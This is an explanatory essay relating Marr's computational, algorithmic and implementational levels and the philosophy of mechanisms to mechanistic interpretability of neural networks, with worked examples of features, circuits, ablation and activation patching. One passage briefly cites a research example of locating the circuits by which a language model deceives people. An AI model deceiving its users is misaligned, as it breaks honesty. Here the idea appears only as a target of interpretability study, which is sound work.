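# Marr's levels and mechanistic explanation applied to neural networks

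## Marr's three levels, and what researchers find inside a neural network

Marr's levels of analysis, now called the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels, are three kinds of question about any machine that processes information, such as a brain, a cash register or a computer program. The computational level concerns what the machine computes, and why it computes that rather than something else. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out the levels in his book *Vision*, published in 1982, two years after his death.

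Philosophers of neuroscience later took up the related question of what makes a description of a mechanism an explanation rather than only a list of parts. A mechanism is a set of parts whose activities are organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. Biologists explain a heartbeat or a nerve impulse by describing its mechanism.

Both lines of thought apply to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators. Engineers train these networks instead of writing them, so nobody has a design that shows how they work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study trained networks to find out, and they have identified many parts. Marr faced much the same situation in brain science around 1970, and he developed his levels because he was dissatisfied with it.

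### What recordings from single cells left out

Marr told the story in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*. In 1953 the physiologist Horace Barlow reported on single nerve cells in the frog's retina. One type fired most strongly when something like a small black disc moved quickly back and forth in front of the eye. An intact frog that sees such a disc will often turn towards it, jump and snap, so Barlow took the cells to be bug detectors. Later discoveries included cells in the visual cortex that responded to hands. In 1972 Barlow stated as a dogma that a description of what single nerve cells transmit and how they respond to one another is complete enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system.

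Marr had believed something similar. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, according to which each of its 15 million Purkinje cells can learn more than 200 patterns. A decade later he still thought something like it might be correct, but he was disappointed that it didn't help anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm. The theory implied that a versatile arm would need a very large and rather simple memory at some point, but it didn't explain why or what the memory should contain. Meanwhile, nobody in the 1970s recorded clear new cells for high-level perception, and Barlow himself moved to psychophysics, the measurement of what people can and cannot perceive.

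Marr argued that recording from cells describes their behaviour but does not explain it. His example was the apocryphal "grandmother cell", which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. Finding such a cell would show that it exists, but not why the brain has it or how the brain constructs it from the outputs of cells that physiologists already knew about. Marr held that people who really knew these answers could program them on a computer, and the discovery of hand detectors had not enabled anybody to program a hand detector.

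So Marr went to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where people were trying to build machines that see. They had found that even picking out the edges of an object is difficult, because texture fills an image with false edges and a real edge may fade out after a short stretch. Researchers kept inventing new edge finders without stating precisely what an edge finder should compute, so nobody could say which one was best. Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio decided that the field needed an analysis of the task itself, one that would hold for any hardware that performed it.

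### The cash register

Marr's example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. It performs addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as 3 and 4 to 7. The properties of addition do not depend on how the numbers are written or which method is used to add them.

That is only half of the computational level. The other half is why the register adds the prices and does not, say, multiply them. Marr's answer was that shoppers already have firm views about how a bill should behave:

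1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something.
2. The order in which the cashier rings up the goods makes no difference.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
4. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund leaves the shopper with nothing to pay.

In algebra these are *x* + 0 = *x*, *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*, (*x* + *y*) + *z* = *x* + (*y* + *z*), and *x* + (−*x*) = 0. The four conditions do not strictly define addition, though Marr called it a mathematical theorem that they do. A register that rolled over to zero at $100 would charge $10 for goods priced at $60 and $50, and it would still obey all four rules. Ruling it out requires a further condition, for instance that ten copies of an item cost ten times as much as one. The error does little damage to his argument that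 facts about shopping, not facts about registers, determine which function the machine ought to compute.

As Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) complain, most commentators on Marr address only the "what" and forget the "why", which they take to concern the perceiver's physical environment.

A working cash register also needs a way to represent numbers, which is where the algorithmic level begins. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each system makes some information explicit and other information harder to see. For example, it is easy to tell whether a number is a power of ten in Arabic numerals, or a power of two in binary. The choice of numerals also affects which procedures are practical, and multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. Most registers use decimal digits and the method that children learn at school. To add 37 and 25, the register adds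 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the 2, carries the 1, and adds 3, 2 and 1 to get 6, giving 62.

Marr pointed out that even after someone has chosen the numerals, there are usually several procedures for addition. For example, *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) shows that a single number base allows a range of carrying schemes, and that how easily simple neural networks learn to add depends closely on which scheme their trainers choose.

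The implementational level, the last of the three, concerns the physical materials that carry out a procedure. A child may follow the right-to-left procedure with a pencil, and a register may follow the same one with wires and transistors. Marr's favourite example was a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children. Marr called it "monstrously ungainly", but it played tic-tac-toe using a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose.

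### How the levels hang together

Marr said that the three levels are only loosely coupled, though hardware constrains the choice of algorithm. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has comparable numbers of connections and logic gates, so algorithms that do many things at once suit brains better. In a later chapter of *Vision*, *In Defense of the Approach*, a sceptic asks Marr whether the levels are really independent. "Not really," Marr replies, though he thinks the computational theory comes close, since only the task determines it. Eliasmith and Kolbeck (2015), in *Marr's Attacks*, also read him as trying to integrate the levels, with higher and lower levels constraining each other.

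Because the levels are only loosely coupled, some phenomena are explained at only one or two of them. The afterimage that lingers after you stare at a light bulb is mainly due to the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube, by contrast, is a wire-frame drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations as you look at it. Part of the explanation must be a network of neurons with two stable states, but few people would be satisfied with an account that never mentioned that the flat drawing fits two different solid cubes equally well.

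Marr wanted all three levels but gave the most weight to the computational one. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. The structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense only once we understand aerodynamics. He argued that the computations behind perception depend more on the problem than on the hardware, so an algorithm is easier to understand by studying the problem it solves than the mechanism that runs it. We can learn how the retina's output cells behave from their wiring, but we need some of the mathematics of filtering images to understand why they respond to small circular patches, with a centre and a surround that work against each other. *In Defense of the Approach* argues that it would be pointless to try to understand a fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, by watching the transistors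 of an IBM 370 as they run it, because that is too difficult.

Marr also drew support from earlier work on stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the two eyes' images. Several people had proposed neural networks for this problem without first stating it precisely. According to Marr, almost all of these networks computed the wrong thing.

Pillow (2024), a neuroscientist, charges Marr with "undue favouritism" towards the computational level at the expense of the other two. Marr himself imagined a sceptic with a sharper objection, that neurons might have no easy way to implement the far better of two theories of a process. He granted that this had probably happened already. The equations that recover an object's shape from its shading may be unreasonably hard for neurons to solve, and people may get by on a "poor man's version". Marr defended the work on the equations as indispensable background.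 That seems fair, but he conceded a lot, because researchers cannot work out which approximation a given system uses from a computational theory alone. They also have to examine the system.

### What a trained network is

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of several input numbers by a number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule, such as replacing anything below zero with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. For example, if a neuron has two inputs, 3 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −2, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the activation is 0. If the second input drops to 0, the activation is 1.5. So this neuron is active when the first input is present without the second. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, and each layer works on the numbers that earlier layers produced.

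Weights, which stay fixed once training is over, are easy to confuse with activations, which change with every input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the activations in Claude, the company's chatbot, as the long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out.

The weights start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent, rather than a person, adjusts them. For a language model, the computer feeds in some text, has the network predict the next word (or piece of a word) and measures how wrong the prediction was. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made the error smaller, adjusts all the weights accordingly and moves on to the next piece of text. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the predictions are good. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei quotes his Anthropic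 co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

Most current language models are transformers, which have attention heads as well as neurons. A neuron works on one position in the text at a time, while an attention head moves information between positions. At each word, the head computes a weight for each earlier word, then brings in a mixture of information from those words in those proportions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a well-known pattern of this kind, the induction head. If a text contains A followed by B and later A again, one part of the pattern matches the new A to the old one, and another part copies B forward as the likely next word.

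Barlow had to record from one cell at a time. For researchers who study artificial networks, access to the parts is no longer the difficulty, because they can record every activation at once, silence or stimulate any neuron, and repeat the experiment on any input.

### Features

A feature is a pattern of activation, often a direction in the space of activations, that researchers take to stand for something. Suppose a layer has just two neurons, whose activations are (1, 1) on texts about rain and (1, −1) on texts about music. The first neuron's activation is the same for both subjects, so it can't be used alone to distinguish them. Multiplying each pair of activations by (1, 1), entry by entry, and adding the results gives 1 + 1 = 2 for rain and 1 − 1 = 0 for music. The direction (1, 1) is therefore a rain feature, and (1, −1) is a music feature by the same arithmetic. A text about both rain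 and music would give (2, 0), which scores 2 on each feature even though the second neuron's activation is zero.

Early researchers looked for features in single neurons and sometimes found them. Amodei reports that image-recognition networks contained neurons much like the "Jennifer Aniston" neurons of brain research, each of which responds to a particular person or concept. These are real examples of Marr's grandmother cell. But Anthropic (2023) judged the neuron a poor unit for human understanding because so many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things, and cited one that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a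 far longer list in which only a few entries are nonzero at a time, and they treated each entry as a feature. Amodei reports that they found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

In 2026 opinion began to shift back towards using neurons as the units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of units as the entries of a sparse autoencoder. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that much of the field misread the early evidence for superposition. He estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), who are Cammarata's colleagues at the company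 Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

Whichever unit researchers choose, they still have to work out what it represents, and Marr had seen how that can go wrong. *In Defense of the Approach* mentions cells that physiologists called blob detectors, although the cells also responded to a line, an edge or a pair of blobs. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a similar problem with a feature that researchers had labelled "God", which might turn out to be active on any vaguely religious text. The interpretation can also depend on whether researchers look at what activates a neuron or at how the neuron affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John", both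 when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections among them, that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. The claim that a network contains a feature for plural nouns is about one pattern of activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a circuit claim also specifies which features depend on which.

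Suppose, as an invented example, that a small language model is given "The keys on the table" and has to continue with "is" or "are". One neuron activates on plural nouns, including "keys". An attention head at the last word attends mostly to the subject of the sentence and copies the plural signal to the last word's position. A later neuron receives the signal and raises the score of "are". The two neurons, the head and the connections between them make up a circuit for subject-verb agreement.

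Real circuits can be nearly as tidy, at least in networks trained to be sparse. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models in which researchers forced the vast majority of the weights to be zero. One model had to close a string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. Early in the network, one neuron detected quotation marks of either type and another distinguished single from double. A later attention step found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the string. This circuit still did the task after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted only the circuit's few connections.

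Those two tests check whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and whether it is necessary. The standard term for a sufficient circuit is "faithful". *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) calls a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task after researchers corrupt every connection outside the circuit. OpenAI cautions that large parts of its sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted and that these models are much smaller than the leading ones.

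### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means removing or neutralising it and seeing what happens to the model's behaviour. In the invented model, researchers could set the copying head's output to zero. If the model then picks "is" and "are" equally often after "The keys on the table", the head was doing something that agreement requires. If nothing changes, agreement may not require the head.

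Zero is not always a neutral value, though, because the rest of the network may never have received a zero from that component during training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews the alternatives. Substituting the component's average activation helps somewhat, but the average can be just as unusual. If the activations are spread evenly around a circle, for example, their average is the centre, which is not a value the component produces. Another option is to substitute the component's activation on a different input for the same task, which is a value it does produce.

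Activation patching uses such substitutions more deliberately and takes three runs of the network. In each run, researchers subtract the model's score for "is" from its score for "are". For the invented model, the difference might be −3 on "The key on the table", which means it strongly prefers "is", and +3 on "The keys on the table". The third run uses the first sentence again but replaces the copying head's activation with its activation from the second run. Everything else the model receives is singular. If the difference is now +2, the patch has moved it 5 of the 6 points between the two sentences, so most of the information that settles the verb must pass through that head.

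Researchers run the experiment in either direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes copying a state from a normal run into a corrupted one to see whether the behaviour comes back, while *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes putting the corrupted activation into the normal run. Both are interventions in the sense used in the theory of causation, because the researcher sets one variable to a chosen value and observes the effects, which can't be established from correlations between activations and words alone.

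Both methods can mislead. Suppose the invented model has a second head that also copies the plural signal. Ablating the first will then change little, even though the model uses it. Patching can have the opposite problem, making a pathway look important when the model does not normally use it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recounts a case from Makelov and colleagues in which a patch changed the model's answer by activating a normally inactive pathway, and so revealed nothing about how the model usually gets its answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effects carry over to examples not used in the search.

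### Marr's questions, put to a circuit

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend Marr's levels to interpretability researchers and use grammar as their example. A claim at the computational level is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. A claim at the algorithmic level is that the model first locates the subject, then identifies whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. A claim at the implementational level is that a particular set of neurons encodes the number of the subject.

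The circuit for "The keys on the table" does not fit neatly into any one of Marr's three levels. It consists of parts, which suggests the implementational level, but a description of what the parts do in order reads like a procedure for making verbs agree, which suggests the algorithmic level. The reason a network that predicts text computes agreement at all presumably has to do with English and with the training, and a diagram of two neurons and a head doesn't show it. If a researcher found such a circuit in a real model, and every ablation and patch came out as predicted, which of Marr's questions would the researcher have answered?

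## Which level a circuit belongs to

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to neural networks disagree about where a circuit such as the agreement circuit belongs. Some put circuits at the implementational level and others at the algorithmic level. Still others apply the levels to how a network learns, and hardly discuss circuits. The choice matters because people tend to treat implementation as the least interesting level, so they may judge how much a circuit explains by its label alone.

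### How researchers assign the levels

In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) recommended Marr's levels to colleagues whose debates kept returning to the same arguments. One of their examples is the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. At the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning, which gradually improves its estimates of how much reward each action will bring. The neural network appears only at the implementational level, along with other software choices, because it is one way to carry out Q-learning.

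These levels describe a method of learning and help clarify some arguments about it. Suppose a critic objects that DQN doesn't know what a ball or a paddle is in Breakout. Hamrick and Mohamed point out that the critic might mean that the goal is wrong, since it rewards points and not knowledge of objects, or that this kind of network is badly suited to representing objects. Neither reading requires checking whether some neuron in the trained network tracks the ball.

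In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) think it is useful to apply Marr's levels to the learning process, but that doing so leaves open what a trained network represents and what it does with its representations. They also think the levels apply only trivially to a trained network until someone interprets it. Without an interpretation, the only "representations" are long lists of activations, and the only "algorithm" is the whole calculation from input to output. This is equally true of a network that has mastered grammar and one that has learned nothing. Once researchers can say what some activations stand for, they can ask what operations the network performs on them. Davies and Khakzar place the search for circuits at this algorithmic level.

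In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) also separates the program a network runs from the learning algorithm that produced it. He sorts methods of explanation by the questions they answer. "What" and "why" questions belong to the computational level, "how" questions to the algorithmic level and "where" questions to the implementational level. To answer a "how" question, researchers have to find the states between input and output and the steps that lead from one state to the next.

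One of his examples is a study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that read sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network could work out the inner brackets first, which gives 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Or it could keep a running total and flip the signs as needed, which gives 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Just after the network has read the 3, the first method should have stored −1, while the running total should be 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read the stored value from the activations, and the results fitted the running total better. They had learned something about how the network does sums without tying the procedure to particular neurons.

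Zednik's other example does concern particular units. Bau and colleagues found units responsible for trees in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they switched these units off, the trees disappeared from the pictures. Zednik counts this as an answer to a "how" question. His "where" questions are about literal location, such as which country a company's servers are in. The finding also answers "where" only if the units correspond to identifiable pieces of hardware, as they can on neuromorphic chips, whose physical layout imitates a neural network.

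He and colleagues take the opposite view and place circuits at the implementational level. They count neurons, attention heads, weights and layers as the parts of a network, and they think the implementational level is for matching parts to functions. In their example of a model that deceives people, researchers at the algorithmic level would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive. At the implementational level, they would ask which circuits carry out the deception and whether these are in one place or spread through the model. The scheme follows brain science, where neurons really are the physical parts. But He and colleagues put sparse autoencoders at the algorithmic level, so a circuit whose parts are sparse autoencoder features is, oddly, an implementational finding made out of algorithmic ones. They concede that the boundaries are not always clear and that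 researchers with different agendas may draw them differently.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, put the study of single neurons at the implementational level and the study of circuits at the algorithmic level, though they say the match is rough. Their example of a circuit comes from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. These steps are naturally described as a procedure. But earlier in the same chapter, they say that the physical substrate of a language model is computer hardware, which would put single neurons, like circuits, above the implementational level.

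In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because where one level ends and the next begins tends to be a choice that needs an argument. Angelou puts circuits, and the experiments that ablate them, at the algorithmic level, which leaves graphics processors (GPUs), memory and the errors they introduce at the implementational level. For example, a computer may store one third as 0.333333343, and such errors can build up over a long calculation.

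Marr's wording favours Zednik and Angelou, because he asked how an algorithm is physically realised. An artificial neuron is a small calculation, not a physical object, and the part of a chip that performs it may work on a different neuron a moment later. If an engineer copies the weights to another make of chip, the agreement circuit stays the same. Still, He and colleagues have a reason to want another level. Hardly anyone who wants to understand a model's grammar cares about its chips, and if everything above the chips is algorithmic, a single weight is on the same level as a complete procedure for making verbs agree.

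### Marr's missing level

An earlier version of Marr's levels included one that might help place circuits. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), which appeared six years before *Vision*, listed four levels instead of three. The theory of the computation was at the top, with algorithms below it. Next came "mechanisms", such as adders, multipliers and memories, and at the bottom was the study of basic components, such as transistors, neurons and synapses.

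He explained the extra level with the Fourier transform. Someone with adders, multipliers and fast digital memory will use the fast Fourier transform, which works step by step. Someone with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method that processes the whole image at once. Both methods compute the same transform. The hardware largely determines which mechanisms are available, and the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and those mechanisms.

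Some interpretability findings fit this level well. Marr's list includes memories that look things up by content rather than by address. An induction head is very close to being one, because it looks up what followed the current word the last time it appeared. A model can use an induction head for many tasks, just as a computer can use one adder for many programs. The circuit for "The keys on the table" carries out a whole task from start to finish, so it corresponds to a program, not to a mechanism in Marr's sense.

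So only some circuits belong at the fourth level. That level also assumes an order of events that doesn't hold for trained networks, in which Marr's engineer has a stock of mechanisms and picks an algorithm to suit them. The designers of a transformer supply attention heads in advance, but training produces the induction heads, along with everything else in the model that comes to rely on them. Researchers have to find out whether a given circuit is a general-purpose mechanism or part of one particular procedure, for instance by ablating it and checking how many different behaviours get worse.

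*Vision* has no separate level for mechanisms. Hamrick and Mohamed considered splitting the algorithmic level in two, as in the 1976 version of the framework, but kept three levels.

### Implementation of what?

Perhaps a circuit has no level of its own and counts as an implementation only relative to what it implements. The agreement circuit implements the three-step procedure for choosing a verb. It is also a specification that software implements by turning its neurons and heads into multiplications of large tables of numbers, which a chip carries out.

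Hamrick and Mohamed treat levels this way, though they don't emphasize it. They put DQN's network at the implementational level, then give the part that processes images three levels of its own. Its goal is to turn an image into a compact description that doesn't change when an object moves to one side. Its algorithm is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. Its implementation is the way a processor carries out the filtering. The convolutional network is therefore both part of the implementation of Q-learning and the algorithm for processing images.

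If levels are relative, He and colleagues do not contradict Angelou, and both are right. He and colleagues compare the circuit with the grammatical procedure above it, while Angelou compares it with the hardware below. Anyone who calls a circuit "implementational" should therefore say what it implements.

A researcher who zooms in from the model to a head, and from the head to a neuron, may mistake each step for a move down one of Marr's levels. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, warn against this confusion. In what they call levels of organisation, a whole is above its parts, so a brain is above its regions and a region is above its neurons. Marr's levels are different kinds of analysis of the same thing. In the cash register, addition and the carrying of the 1 are both descriptions of the whole register, not a larger object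 and one of its pieces.

The main example is the neural integrator, a couple of clusters of cells in the brainstem that help hold the eyes in position. This network receives signals about how fast the eye is moving and integrates them, adding up the velocity over time, to produce signals about where the eye should be. It computes integration rather than, say, multiplication because an eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity. Even a network this small therefore has its own computational level, which includes an explanation of why it computes what it does.

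The same goes for parts of artificial networks. We can ask what the copying head in the agreement circuit computes and why that is useful, how it does so, and what hardware runs it. Being a small part doesn't make it implementational. Keller and Eisenmann's division therefore looks doubtful, because their implementational findings differ from their algorithmic ones mainly in that a neuron is smaller than a circuit. The argument that circuits are implementational because they consist of parts is no better, because Bechtel and Shagrir themselves associate the algorithmic level with how a mechanism's parts are organised, which is much of what a circuit diagram shows.

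We can still use relative levels despite the warning, as long as we track whether we are changing what we are studying or the question we are asking about it. Moving from the whole model to one head changes what we are studying, while moving from the grammatical procedure to the circuit that carries it out changes only the question.

### Levels as degrees of detail

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise version of Marr's levels to help identify which features of a system matter for consciousness. It uses an idea from physics called coarse-graining. A physicist who describes a gas by its temperature and pressure ignores the positions of its molecules, and so groups together a vast number of arrangements that have the same temperature and pressure. Under this proposal, the implementational level contains every physical detail. Grouping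 all the implementations that run the same algorithm gives the algorithmic level. Grouping all the algorithms that compute the same function, such as the many ways to sort a list, then gives the computational level.

Let *g* map each physical state to an algorithmic state, and let *h* map each algorithmic state to a computational one. A physical state *s* determines both *g*(*s*) and *h*(*g*(*s*)). But because both maps are many-to-one, we can't infer the algorithm from the function, or the hardware from the algorithm.

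This avoids mixing up parts and wholes, since every level describes the entire system. It also clarifies what it means for levels to be relative. A description of the agreement circuit is coarser than a description of the chip's electrical state and finer than the three-step grammatical procedure. Chandaria and colleagues accept that there could be any number of levels in between. But they can't tell us which level should be called the algorithm, because someone has to decide when two systems are running the same algorithm before *g* can lump anything together.

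Chandaria and colleagues equate the computational level, Marr's top level, with the mapping from inputs to outputs, which leaves out Marr's "why". Suppose a town buys a supermarket's old cash register and uses it to total the votes from its polling stations. The machine goes through the same kinds of states as before and still computes addition, so coarse-graining (lumping its states together) gives the same result in both places. But the reason addition is the right function has changed from one about shopping to one about elections. Coarse-graining can't reveal this change because the reason lies outside the machine.

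Bechtel and Shagrir look for that reason in the environment. Chandaria and colleagues instead divide implementation into finer levels and put a system's coupling with its environment among these, at the opposite end from the computational level. This may suit a theory of consciousness, where the question is how much detail matters, but as an account of Marr it covers only "what", "how" and "where". They write that a coarser description is "not a different kind of description", which is false when the description has to answer "why".

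### "Mere implementation" in the 1980s

Psychologists had a similar argument forty years ago about connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple units. According to one connectionist model, the brain spreads each memory over many connections, which also hold other memories. Broadbent (1985), in *A question of levels*, granted that memory probably works this way but considered this a fact about implementation. He argued that psychology is properly about the computational level, so psychological experiments had no bearing on whether memories are stored this way.

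Rumelhart and McClelland, who invented the model, replied in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985) that Broadbent had forgotten the algorithmic level, where they said their model and most psychological theories belonged. Broadbent had pointed out that a network with distributed memories can't compute anything that a system with separate memories can't. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that two ways of sorting a list also give the same result, but one may become hopelessly slow as the list grows while the other doesn't. Psychologists measure how long people take and how their performance suffers under difficult conditions, which can help to tell one algorithm from another.

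Rumelhart and McClelland thought that many of their critics were comparing connectionist networks to assembly code. A programmer may write in Pascal, which people can read fairly easily, and a compiler then translates the program into assembly code, which is much closer to the machine. On this view, if a network is the assembly code for some tidier psychological theory, psychologists could just state the theory. They replied that the two versions are certain to match only if someone wrote the Pascal first. If the programmer worked in assembly code from the start, there may be no Pascal program that corresponds to it exactly.

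This seems to me the most useful point in the whole exchange for anyone who studies trained networks.

A language model learns its grammar in training, not from a program that someone wrote and compiled into weights. So "find the subject, check its number, choose the verb" may describe the model's computation exactly, roughly or hardly at all, and researchers have to examine the model to find out which.

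Rumelhart and McClelland preferred a comparison with physics, which Paul Smolensky had suggested to them. Newton's mechanics is simpler than quantum theory and gives practically the same predictions for everyday objects, but in some situations it fails and physicists need quantum theory. Similarly, a traditional model of reading might give each word its own detector, and its designer then has to decide whether a word has one detector or three. In a distributed network, something can behave like half a detector. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that there may be many sublevels within the algorithmic level.

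Smolensky's *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) placed connectionist models at a level of their own, below symbols and concepts but above nerve cells. Smolensky noted that training gives a network example inputs and outputs but doesn't specify the values of the units in between. The same year, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism on the grounds that thinking works on structured symbols, somewhat as a logic program does. In their view, a network without such symbols can't explain thought, and a network with them only implements the symbolic program, so psychologists can ignore it.

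In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) agreed that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but argued that this would make it irrelevant only if the level above were independent of the machinery, which it isn't. For example, one way to add two numbers is to repeatedly move 1 from the second to the first until the second is zero. Adding a million and a million this way would take a million steps. Most people can do the sum in less than a second, and by a common estimate the brain has time for only about a hundred consecutive steps in that time. The speed of neurons therefore rules out this algorithm. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that the firing of neurons may not be the right thing to count, but as Chater and Oaksford replied, even a hundred times as many steps would still be a severe limit. Transformers face a similar limit because they have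 a fixed number of layers in which to compute each next word.

### When "only implementation" is a finding

He and colleagues observe that much interpretability research has focused on implementational questions, and that some has started to address the algorithmic level. This is true under their definitions, because a claim about which heads and neurons do something is implementational whatever those components do. Much of the same research is algorithmic under Angelou's definitions, and changing the classification requires no new experiment.

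The definition of "mechanistic" can affect which level a circuit is assigned to. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) uses the word narrowly, for a network's architecture and training algorithm, which he regards as implementation, but he notes that some people use "mechanism" for everything internal that contributes to behaviour. On the narrow use, mechanistic interpretability is about implementation by definition.

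He and colleagues also complain that researchers have neglected the computational level. This complaint doesn't depend on labels in the same way, because none of the schemes above puts circuits at the computational level, and moving a circuit between the two lower levels doesn't explain why the model computes what it does.

"Only implementation" can be a real finding about a circuit, but it requires first stating what the circuit implements and then checking whether the circuit predicts anything that the simpler description doesn't. Suppose the invented agreement model is given "The key to the cabinets in the offices near the stations". The three-step procedure predicts "is", because the subject is "key". But suppose the copying head gives "key" a weight of 0.4, more than any other word, and gives each of the three plural nouns 0.2. The plural signal that reaches the end of the sentence is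 then 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its full strength. If the later neuron becomes active at anything above 0.5, the model will output "are".

If a real model made this mistake, its circuit would explain something that the procedure gets wrong, so it would be misleading to call the circuit a mere implementation of the procedure. But if two models with quite different circuits gave the same answers, made the same mistakes and broke down on the same sentences, it would be fair to call the differences between their circuits implementation details, as far as agreement is concerned.

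## What makes a description of parts a mechanistic explanation

A circuit at any of Marr's levels describes parts of a network, but a long description of something's parts can still fail to explain what it does. Since about 2000, philosophers of science have tried to work out what else an explanation needs. They took most of their examples from biology, but their tests are easy to apply to a circuit in a language model.

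### Parts, activities and organisation

Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, argue that biologists rarely explain something by deriving it from a law, which was the standard philosophical view of how scientists explain things for much of the twentieth century. In the last phase of respiration, for example, cells use oxygen and make ATP, the molecule that stores their energy, in a ratio of one to three. The ratio holds because the main process that makes ATP occurs three times in the sequence of reactions that turns the oxygen into water, and calling the ratio a law wouldn't explain this.

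*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), one of the most cited accounts of such explanations, defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across the gap between the cells, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Organisation matters because the molecules can't drift across unless the cells are close together. If biologists draw a process as A → B → C but can't say what activity the second arrow stands for, their explanation has a gap there, according to Machamer and colleagues.

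Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The heart, for example, pumps blood only if its four chambers contract and relax, and its four valves prevent backflow, with the right timing. They worry that defining mechanisms as having a start and a finish makes them seem linear, when many respond continuously to their surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that requires only parts whose organised activities are responsible for some phenomenon, without requiring regularity or a function.

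All of these definitions start from a phenomenon. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, point out that a worm has mechanisms only for things it does, such as backing away from a touch. The definitions also distinguish mechanisms from aggregates. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, describe an aggregate as a whole whose properties are sums of its parts' properties and don't depend on how the parts are arranged. Two stacked toothpicks are more than an aggregate because together they can catapult a raisin, which neither can do alone.

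### Which parts belong to the mechanism

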